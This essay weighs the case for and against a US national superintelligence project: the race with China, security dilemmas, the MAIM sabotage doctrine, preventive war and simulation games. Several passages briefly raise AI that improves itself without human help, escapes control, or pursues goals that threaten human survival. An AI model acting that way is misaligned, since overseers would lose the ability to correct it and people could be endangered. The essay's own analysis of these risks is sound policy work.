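Theft is the danger that advocates stress most. A pause makes it worse by giving foreign spies six more months to try to copy the most advanced model from American servers. The LessWrong post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against states would slow both safety research and capabilities research a lot. Even a 10% slowdown would move the American date from 24 months to almost 27 and use up nearly three months of the lead.

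The country's leaders must also choose to use the lead for safety. They would have to stop work on the most powerful weapon in history because of evidence that might be ambiguous, and without knowing exactly how far ahead they were. If their intelligence agencies estimated the lead at between three and 21 months, they could safely pause for only three months. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, but any president would face the same difficulty.

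The last requirement is that China does not speed up too much in response. Even if both countries accelerate equally, the lead shrinks, because a rival that is a fixed amount of work behind finishes that work sooner. In this example, an American project that made research 50% faster would lengthen the lead only if China's research sped up by less than about 29%. Aschenbrenner expects an all-out Chinese effort whatever Washington does, because Chinese leaders will see the same leaps in capability and the same trillion-dollar data centers. If he is right, the United States would lose little of its lead by starting a project, but it could lose most of it if Chinese leaders would otherwise have held back.

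### Kreps's argument for speed

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, defends speed for a different reason in the RAND collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. That uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, and a shorter period of it would give governments less time to misjudge each other. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

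She also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it to model how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or how the rival would interpret a troop movement. If several countries ran separate systems but agreed on how to test them, their forecasts might converge, and leaders would be less likely to start a war by mistake.

Kreps argues for developing AGI quickly and in view of others. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published evaluations, the size of training runs and disclosures about models. She warns against treating AGI as a secret weapon and does not propose a state project. Aschenbrenner's project would have the speed she wants without the openness, so by her reasoning it could deepen the uncertainty she considers most dangerous. Kreps concedes that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, since a country that discloses its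 progress may lose out to one that does not.

Her argument also depends on how long the ambiguous period would otherwise last. She expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, who writes in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If his forecast is closer, little of the ambiguous period is left for a crash program to cut short. The uncertainty also might not end with AGI, because governments would then start to wonder who was close to superintelligence.

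### A design for a safer project

Some of the critics' fears concern how a project would be run, and a better design might reduce them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have one. She asks what it would need if it did, and proposes seven features:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership at fixed intervals, whenever they scale up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
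2. Anyone on the technical staff can halt a training run at once, though longer pauses need approval from higher up. At set checkpoints, such as before the project uses a new model internally, the team must present evidence that going on is safe.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, decides whether the project may pass each checkpoint. Passing takes a supermajority.
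4. Internal auditors check the safety work, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division tracks foreign progress and plans for crises, including a coup from inside the project. It is independent of the builders, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
6. A national laboratory develops ways to verify an international agreement, possibly with other countries.
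7. The project limits how much AI systems may speed up its research, so that people can still review the work.

The board would have more power than its predecessors. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee could only advise, and the Department of Energy can reject recommendations from the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons sites. A single project could also apply one threshold for pausing to all its work. Companies find this hard. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer is overtaking it.

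These features address haste and, in part, military control and secrecy. They do much less to change how China would interpret the project. They would also slow the project, as Hastings-Woodhouse admits, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a system much more capable than today's is safe. She thinks pauses are therefore likely, and that the project should be willing to abandon rapid development altogether. If Congress funded a project to beat China, the project's leaders would be under pressure to drop the features that made it safer.

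### Where the two sides part

The disagreement over a national project comes down to eight questions:

1. Would a single project end the race among American AI companies, or add one between states?
2. Would China see a large American lead as a reason to negotiate or a reason to attack?
3. Would China mobilize even without an American project? The Soviet atomic bomb program offers a historical test.
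4. Would political deadlines take away the time for safety work that a lead is meant to provide?
5. Would civilian uses flourish after the military ones, as Aschenbrenner expects from the history of nuclear power and jet aircraft, or would defense leadership shape the technology for good?
6. If Washington treated superintelligence as a matter of national survival so that it acted in time, what powers might it claim?
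7. Could outside scientists and foreign inspectors check the safety of a project that had to keep its work from spies?
8. Would a government stop a project after spending so much money and prestige on it?

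## Would a state project add to the racing already under way?

American companies are already racing one another to build more capable AI, and they would continue even if Congress never funded a national project. Critics therefore have to show that a project would add to the danger that already exists in December 2026, which is harder than showing that racing is dangerous. Advocates face a similar test, because a project helps the United States only if it adds something to the American lead that the companies would not.

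### The commercial race

Companies already spend far more on AI than the Manhattan Project cost, which was roughly $35 billion in today's money. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, says American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centers to create AGI. They would need many of these anyway to serve their existing customers. But if they spent $300 billion a year and only a fifth of it went toward AGI, that would still be $60 billion.

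The historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison with the atomic bomb obscures where AI came from. His October 2026 column in Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'"), traces the technology to private business and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms. In 1942 no company could have made money by building a bomb, so the American effort began only when the government paid for it. A government that started an AGI project now would join a race that already exists, and it could not end that race by canceling the project.

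American officials talk as if the state were racing too. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says of the race, "We intend to win it." The Common Dreams opinion piece *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* attacks a social media post in which the Department of Energy called for one.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a race for military supremacy from one for economic supremacy. In a military race, a government would guard its best systems and keep advanced chips away from its rival. An economic race is more like a scramble to secure oil.

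Much of what the Trump administration has done fits an economic race. On its website, it promises economic and security rewards to whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem." Transformer reports that the White House adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction." Phenomenal World (2025) described a shift from withholding chips to exporting American chips, data storage and models around the world.

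The administration has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race. A government that thought everything depended on building superintelligence first would be foolish to sell the hardware to its main rival. A national AGI project would therefore change what the United States was racing for, even if American companies built AI no faster than before.

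### Is China racing to superintelligence?

When the Commission published its proposal in 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist who called the Commission's evidence threadbare searched its 793-page report for support for this claim and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

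Transformer reports that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had already told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, calls the race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction." In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He also co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper on how technology companies used the story to seek military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. Transformer's article draws on that paper. The lobbying alone does not show whether China is pursuing superintelligence, because companies can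 profit from a true warning as well as a false one.

China's own plans are better evidence, and they mostly concern putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed the world without giving one country permanent control of it.

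Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralize computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI by scaling up models would require. This is stronger evidence about Beijing's intentions than the wording of any plan, because a government can leave a secret goal out of a published plan but would struggle to hide the work needed to reach it.

But it does not show why China has held back. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. VandeHei also reports that Huawei's chips are well behind Nvidia's. If a shortage of chips explains China's restraint, it could end when supply improves, whatever Washington does. If China's leaders care more about adoption, the restraint is more likely to last, so an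 American project that ended it would make a bigger difference.

Chinese companies are less restrained than the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though with much smaller budgets than their American rivals. Transformer puts Zhipu's fundraising, including its stock market listing, at around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. VandeHei nevertheless puts China's models about half a year behind the best American ones.

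There were signs of change in November 2026. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training." Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, "a very plain idea." jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

That month the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may see the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for a slowdown.

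It is harder to argue now than in 2024 that Beijing is not paying attention to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders would understand the purpose of an American project better than they would have then. On the public evidence, Chinese companies are in the commercial race and the Chinese state wants to spread their products, but the state is not trying to build superintelligence first.

Even so, the US and Chinese governments already react to each other. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the US came to support American companies pursuing AGI while trying to slow China, beginning with broad export controls in October 2022. According to Phenomenal World, those controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect," in which tighter American measures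 push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. A state project would add to this existing rivalry, and critics overstate their case if they imply that it would create it.

### Four ways a project could add to racing

A project would probably do the most damage by publicly committing the United States to a race. American officials can use slogans about winning without committing to anything, and they have domestic reasons to do so. Rival governments would find it harder to dismiss a law that funded a program "dedicated to racing."

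Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 50% chance that the US government is committed to building superintelligence first. They expect a committed government to use race slogans 90% of the time and an uncommitted one 60% of the time, because the slogans also help win votes and sell chips. Hearing the slogans would then raise their estimate only to 60%. If they expect a committed government to fund a national project 50% of the time and an uncommitted one only 5% of the time, seeing the project funded would raise their estimate from 50% to about 91%.

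Those figures are made up, but there is some evidence that official wording matters. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account. But the plan did not propose a race to AGI, and a project that explicitly did so would make it even harder for those people to argue for guardrails.

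Extra money would matter less, at least while investors remain enthusiastic. If American companies were spending $400 billion a year, a project that spent the Manhattan Project's entire $35 billion in one year would add less than 9%. But at its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of the country's annual output, and a project that took the same share now would spend more than $100 billion a year.

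Even that much money might not speed up AI development much. VandeHei calls electricity the biggest bottleneck on American AI construction, and power plants and chip factories take time to build even with a larger budget. Some federal money would also replace private money, because a company with a government contract could spend less of its own.

A state project would add more to the race in a downturn. If investors lost patience, companies would have to cancel data centers and lay off researchers, and the race would slow without any treaty. A national project would keep its funding, because a government that had called AGI a matter of survival would find it very hard to stop when share prices fell.

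Lifting commercial and legal limits ranks between money and public commitment in importance. A company has to sell something, so it loses customers if its models are unreliable or embarrassing. It also has to get permits, compete for chips and answer lawsuits. A project with the government as its only customer could ignore the market, and a DX rating, the highest priority for US defense orders, would put it first in line for hardware.

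But the government is already removing some of these limits without a project. A July 2025 order sped up federal permits for data centers. Companies and investors have also used the fear of China to fight regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded stopsb1047.com, a website warning that California's proposed safety-testing law would "let China take the lead on AI." A project would add most to the racing where state laws, the courts and other parts of ordinary politics still slow it down.

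Finally, a national project would give rivals **a single target to match**. A Chinese official who wants to respond to American AI now has to choose which of several companies to match, each with its own products and idea of AGI. VandeHei describes China competing on cheap models, robots and electricity, where it can do well without copying any American lab. A national project would have one budget, one stated goal and perhaps a deadline. Chinese scientists and generals who wanted more money could point to it and ask for the same.

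This effect is moderate and harder to judge than the others. Chinese companies already treat the best American models as a target of sorts, but their government has not made matching them a national goal. Chinese leaders would have reason to match a state project only if they believed that it could work, and it is unclear whether they could then mobilize the country.

A project is therefore most likely to intensify the race between the two states. Its effect on the companies' pace is less certain, because they are already moving quickly with their own money.

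### One project instead of several companies

Aschenbrenner's merged project might even reduce racing, because it could pause more easily than competing labs. Suppose four labs are within three months of one another, and China's best lab is six months behind the leader. If the leading lab stops for four months to fix a safety problem, it will still be two months ahead of China but will fall to fourth place in the United States, so its managers will be reluctant to stop. A merged project with the same lead over China could pause for four months without falling behind a domestic competitor.

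If American labs mostly fear one another, merging them would remove their main reason to rush, but the project would have to absorb every serious competitor. Under the Commission's proposal, the companies would stay in business, so they could keep competing for customers and compete for the project's contracts as well. A company that stayed outside would gain a federally funded rival.

A merger would also pool the labs' resources. If each of the four labs had 500,000 chips, the merged project could use two million in a single training run. Its researchers could share findings that the labs now keep secret and stop repeating one another's experiments. The loss of competition might slow the project down, as monopolies often become complacent, but a state that had created it to beat China would try to prevent that.

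A merger could give managers more freedom to pause, but it could also speed up development when they don't. It would also replace the fear of losing customers with the stronger fear of losing to China. Under the premises of a crash program, racing among American companies would decline, while the race between the United States and China would grow more dangerous.

### The companies' calls to slow down

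In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies said AI development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer, and that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk were among those who agreed. Amodei proposed common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. He and Altman also said outside evaluators should have access to their companies much as employees do.

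If rival companies can agree on a pace, they can get much of the benefit of a merger without a national project. But each company would be tempted to go a little faster than it promised. ABC News listed profit, foreign competition and opposition from Trump among the obstacles. A merged project would need no agreement between its parts, although its government might not want to slow down at all.

American antitrust law also makes it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require a waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, and built their complaint from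 the companies' public statements.

The suit has not established that the companies broke the law, but the threat of liability gives each company a reason to avoid discussing restraint with the others. Congress could remove that reason with a narrow exemption for safety agreements, which would be cheaper than a national project and much less alarming to China. If the aim were to stop American companies from racing each other, it would make sense to try this first.

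Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still opposed a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

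In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a domestic slowdown would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious about a deal.

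A pause might not persuade Beijing. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

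## How rivals would read a declared project, and whether they would try to stop it

If Congress funded a national project, Chinese leaders would learn that the United States was serious about building superintelligence, but much less about how the country planned to use it. They could tolerate a project that gave America better medicines and a richer economy, but they might try to stop one that they expected to leave them without a nuclear deterrent.

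### What makes a security dilemma severe

States that want only safety sometimes end up in ruinous arms races. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this depends on whether a state can tell if its rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack, and on whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage.

A border fort is plainly defensive because it cannot go anywhere, while a tank division can hold a frontier or cross it. Jervis measures advantage partly by cost. If a dollar spent on attack forces the rival to spend three on protection, the attacker has the advantage. He also considers whether a state does better to strike first or to absorb the first blow. His two questions give four possible situations:

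| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell defense from attack** | Most dangerous, because peaceful states arm just as aggressors would | States still alarm each other, but they can protect themselves at a bearable cost |
| **Rivals can tell defense from attack** | Peaceful states can show what they are, but an aggressor is a serious threat | Safest, because peaceful states can build defenses that threaten nobody |

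An AGI project is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because a general-purpose system has no fixed use. Nuclear weapons make this harder because, as Jervis pointed out, they reverse the usual labels. A missile submarine that can destroy cities but not missile silos is defensive in his sense, because it is useful mainly for retaliation. A system that shields cities or hunts submarines weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, so a rival will see it as preparation for an attack.

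The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in a 1990 joint statement, which Katzke and Futerman cite. The statement gave priority to weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would be tempted to strike first. Katzke and Futerman add that Chinese strategists also understand stability as mutual vulnerability. Beijing would probably see Aschenbrenner's hope of overcoming nuclear deterrents as a plan to disarm China.

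Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes and missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could reach very different conclusions about who was ahead.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help inspectors enforce a ban. But a rival that identified the project would still not know its purpose. Satellite photos of a guarded federal data center would not show whether the model inside was being used to design vaccines or to plan a first strike.

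There is no agreed answer to Jervis's question of whether AI favors attackers or defenders. If $1 billion of AI-guided sensors forced China to spend $3 billion on decoys and quieter submarines, attackers would have the advantage. If $300 million of decoys were enough to protect its deterrent, China would have less reason to race. Nobody can measure these costs yet, so leaders will have to act on what they believe the costs to be.

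Rivals may act on false beliefs. In 1914 many European leaders thought that whichever side attacked first would win quickly. That belief helped to start the war, and trench warfare then showed it was false. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, that fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis even if no such strike would work.

A government can make attack less worthwhile without being the first to build AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever leads the race. In Jervis's terms, this would favor the defender. It would also alarm China less than a declared bid for superintelligence, although better defenses against Chinese missiles could still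 cause alarm.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) suggests why China might not believe an American president who promised never to use a decisive advantage against it. Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Governments may miss that settlement because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to lie about it. They may also reject it because it rests on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep.

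Fearon explains preventive war as a problem of promises that nobody can enforce. A rising state might sincerely offer its weaker neighbor generous terms today. In ten years, when it is stronger, it could demand more, and nobody could hold it to the old bargain. The neighbor may therefore fight now, while it still has a chance, even though both would have been better off keeping the bargain.

The threat of retaliation discourages states from breaking trade agreements, but it would not restrain a state with an advantage so decisive that it could disarm every rival. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The president who gave those assurances would also leave office within a few years.

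Aschenbrenner's plan is to offer China noninterference once the United States is clearly winning. A serious difficulty is that China may not trust the United States to keep its word. Suppose Chinese leaders value the offer at 80 if Washington keeps it and 10 if Washington breaks it, and value refusing it and racing on at 50. They should accept only if they see more than a 57% chance that Washington will keep its word. The United States has a practical reason to keep it as long as China can go back to racing, but after a decisive American victory China would have to rely on American goodwill.

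Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. China would then need to be sure that the United States had built the commitment into its systems and could not remove it. Letting China keep comparable systems of its own would be simpler, but the project would then give up the advantage its advocates wanted.

Fearon's later work on signaling distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it means what it says. It can spend money it cannot recover, or stake its reputation on a promise so that backing down would be humiliating. A national project would do both. China would see how badly the United States wanted superintelligence, but not whether it would show restraint afterward. To reassure China, Washington would have to do something that a government bent on domination would refuse, such as accept a limit on its computing power.

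### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that rivals will not trust such promises and will act to stop a project. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think it could succeed only if other powers did not intervene, even though the United States would either gain the means to dominate them or lose control of a system that might kill everyone.

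Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance," its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Each state knows this and holds back. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human help and quickly improve one another.

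The rivals' options form a ladder:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil its work, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. The rival openly attacks its computers or power supply by cyber means.
4. The rival strikes its data centers with missiles or other weapons.
5. The rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

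A rival that starts with mild measures gives the other side a chance to stop, and learns whether those measures are enough. The arrangement works only if AI projects remain easy to watch and damage. A national project with the security that Aschenbrenner proposes would be much harder to penetrate. If China could no longer steal the model or sabotage its training, it would have to give up or escalate to harsher measures.

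### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They find four missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), although he agrees that states would not remain passive.

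Rivals would find it hard to decide what should trigger an attack, because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. If AI did 40% of a lab's research this year, 55% next year and 70% the year after, no single step would seem worth a war. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks suggested drawing a clearer line at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thinks this recursive process would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that waiting until then would leave almost no room for error, and that some people expect the process to move too fast for anyone to respond.

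An earlier line would be hard to draw because AI models improve at many things at once. When a company trains a model to program better for its customers, the model also gets better at AI research. A foreign spy agency would know even less about a new model than the company's engineers, who cannot reliably predict what it will do and often make it more capable after training by giving it better tools.

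Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular. To make the threat, a government needs to know that its rival has crossed the line, but it may need the inspections to find out.

A declared project would partly solve this problem for China, to America's disadvantage. A law that funded a race to AGI would be a much clearer trigger than a gradual rise in automation. It would also come years before there was any dangerous system to attack, so China would have time to prepare.

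Sabotage might also do too little damage to stop a project. Engineers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium plant, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI hardware can be spread over many sites with different chips and owners. Operators who noticed an attack could also switch off the power before it spread.

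Delay alone might not be enough for China. If the United States were 24 months from superintelligence and China 36, sabotage that delayed the Americans by six months would still leave them six months ahead. China would then have to threaten something worse than delay, such as an attack on the power grid or a military base. Abecassis warns that threats of this kind are more likely to escalate than threats to make a project fail.

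The United States could also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Washington could bury its data centers, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits. If China believed the threat, a project could greatly frighten Beijing and still go ahead without being attacked.

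One reply posted under their article defends MAIM as something governments could choose to build. States that wanted stability could put their computing power in a few visible places, disclose how they were using it and leave it unprotected. That would require a lot of cooperation between countries threatening to attack each other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

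### Would one nuclear power attack another?

Miles Brundage thinks preventive war over AI is more likely than the Cold War record suggests. In his chapter of the RAND collection that also contains Kreps's argument for speed, he notes that the superpowers took a long time to develop the ideas, diplomacy and military contacts that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. AI could change the balance within weeks or months, or leaders could believe it had. A government that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might strike on incomplete information.

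In their 2025 working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms. History gives some support for this. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before its first test, and decided against it.

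The Cuban missile crisis, however, suggests that a rival might try to stop a declared project despite the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a case in which the United States risked nuclear war to stop a threatening change. But the missiles were a familiar danger, and American planes had photographed them. Chinese leaders would have to take a similar risk over software whose capabilities they could only estimate.

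A simple calculation shows how much the decision to attack depends on those estimates. Suppose Chinese leaders value continued independence at 1, American domination at 0 and nuclear war at −4. They think an American project has a chance *q* of leading to domination if they leave it alone. An attack has a chance *s* of stopping it, and a chance *e* of starting a nuclear war whether or not it succeeds. Waiting is worth 1 − *q*. Attacking is worth (1 − *e*)(1 − *q* + *qs*) − 4*e*, so attacking is better only if *e* is less than *qs*/(5 − *q* + *qs*).

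| Chance the project leads to domination | Chance an attack stops it | Highest risk of nuclear war worth running |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% |

Leaders who thought domination no better than nuclear war would accept a much higher risk of nuclear war. If the other two chances were both 50%, they would attack whenever that risk was below 33%. Leaders who worried mostly about their own hold on power might well think this way.

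A national project would make US domination seem more likely to China. Concentrating the work in a few places might make an attack easier, although guards and bunkers would make it harder. Washington would also be less able to treat an attack on a federal project as a crime against a company, so escalation would be more likely. A project would therefore probably increase China's motive to attack, but whether it would make an attack more likely is much less certain.

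The RAND work reappeared under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI infers from it that if the danger is greatest when leaders believe in powerful AI, a campaign to explain superintelligence to governments could make war more likely. Yet the same leaders need to understand superintelligence before they will take loss of control seriously. A president who launched a project could hardly avoid explaining the stakes to Beijing, because the speeches needed to win money from Congress would be heard there too.

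Burdette and Demelash think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States could then be the attacker, striking Chinese data centers soon after its own project succeeded. Officials who had called a Chinese AGI intolerable would find it hard to let China build one a year later. The leader may have both the stronger forces and a short time to use them, though critics of a project usually discuss a desperate Chinese attack on the leader instead.

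Brundage assumes private companies will keep leading AI development, and he thinks the danger of war could arise whether a company or a government built superintelligence. China would have reason to fear an American company with such a system if it expected Washington to take control of it. The critics' case against a national project therefore depends on how much danger the project would add, which estimates of the total risk of war do not measure.

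### What happened in 43 simulation games

Since no country has built superintelligence, some researchers have turned to role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented two states and two technology companies.

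Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, without knowing the other teams' choices. It can keep some of its own choices secret even afterward. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI," which changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, another dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

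In "quite a few" games, the losing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. These attacks were usually cyber operations, but sometimes involved troops and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, a contest over chips led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories. Seizing them would hurt an American project without an attack on American soil.

The few agreements to slow down or develop AI together held up poorly, and usually at least one team with a strong research program secretly broke the deal. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

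By the end, the three facilitators were much more worried about a war over AI. Players who feared permanent foreign rule had attacked even when the leader had done careful safety work. The facilitators also came to think that a prior agreement to respect each state's autonomy was critical whenever one AI system was likely to dominate. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and the facilitators could not say what would stop the winner from breaking the agreement.

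Some of the results support the case for a state role. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalization was the most effective way to coordinate companies and gave players the best chance of a good outcome, especially when combined with an international agreement. When both governments in the game stayed largely out of AI, American companies tended to move ahead and neglect safety, which sometimes provoked a violent Chinese response even without a declared national project.

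These results are weak evidence about how often such things would happen. The facilitators helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and then wrote the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Players knew the game would end and that each team had conditions for victory, so a losing team had little reason to save its strength for later. The game also assumes that transformative AI will arrive.

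The choice of players matters too. At least 39 games included people working on AI or training to, and many players came from groups interested in AI risk. About half the games took place in Britain and none in China. The facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. When the Chinese team behaved responsibly or launched a cyberattack, it was usually acting out what Europeans and Americans thought China would do.

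Role-play is better at showing how one decision can lead to another, such as when a rival discovers a secret research program late and attacks it in a panic. To learn whether a declared project makes attacks more likely, researchers could randomly assign similar groups to games with and without a declared project. Chinese officials or scholars would play the Chinese team more convincingly.

### How China read the American moves of autumn 2026

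The American announcements of September and October 2026 were a small test of how China interprets official language about superintelligence. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry said on September 26 that it respected Trump's choice of words and attached importance to it. Trump was already using the term but had not yet signed the renaming order. The ministry had good reason to be polite, because the two governments agreed on their AI dialogue the same day.

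According to ChinaTechNews, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in the journal *Cultural Aspect* that the United States had renamed a disappointing product, and that the new name would not solve AI's economic problems. He said companies had spent huge sums with little gain in productivity outside the technology sector, and that their models could not learn the unwritten knowledge that factory workers use. He also said a few large firms were steering research toward replacing workers instead of helping them.

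In a commentary that Sina carried on October 15, Mei Yang argued that the United States was turning AI into a *guojia zhanlüe jingzheng gongcheng*, a "national strategic competition project." *Gongcheng* can mean engineering in general, but it also appears in the Chinese name of the Three Gorges dam project. Mei read the new name as a message to Americans and foreign competitors that the United States needed to organize the AI contest as a strategic undertaking of the state.

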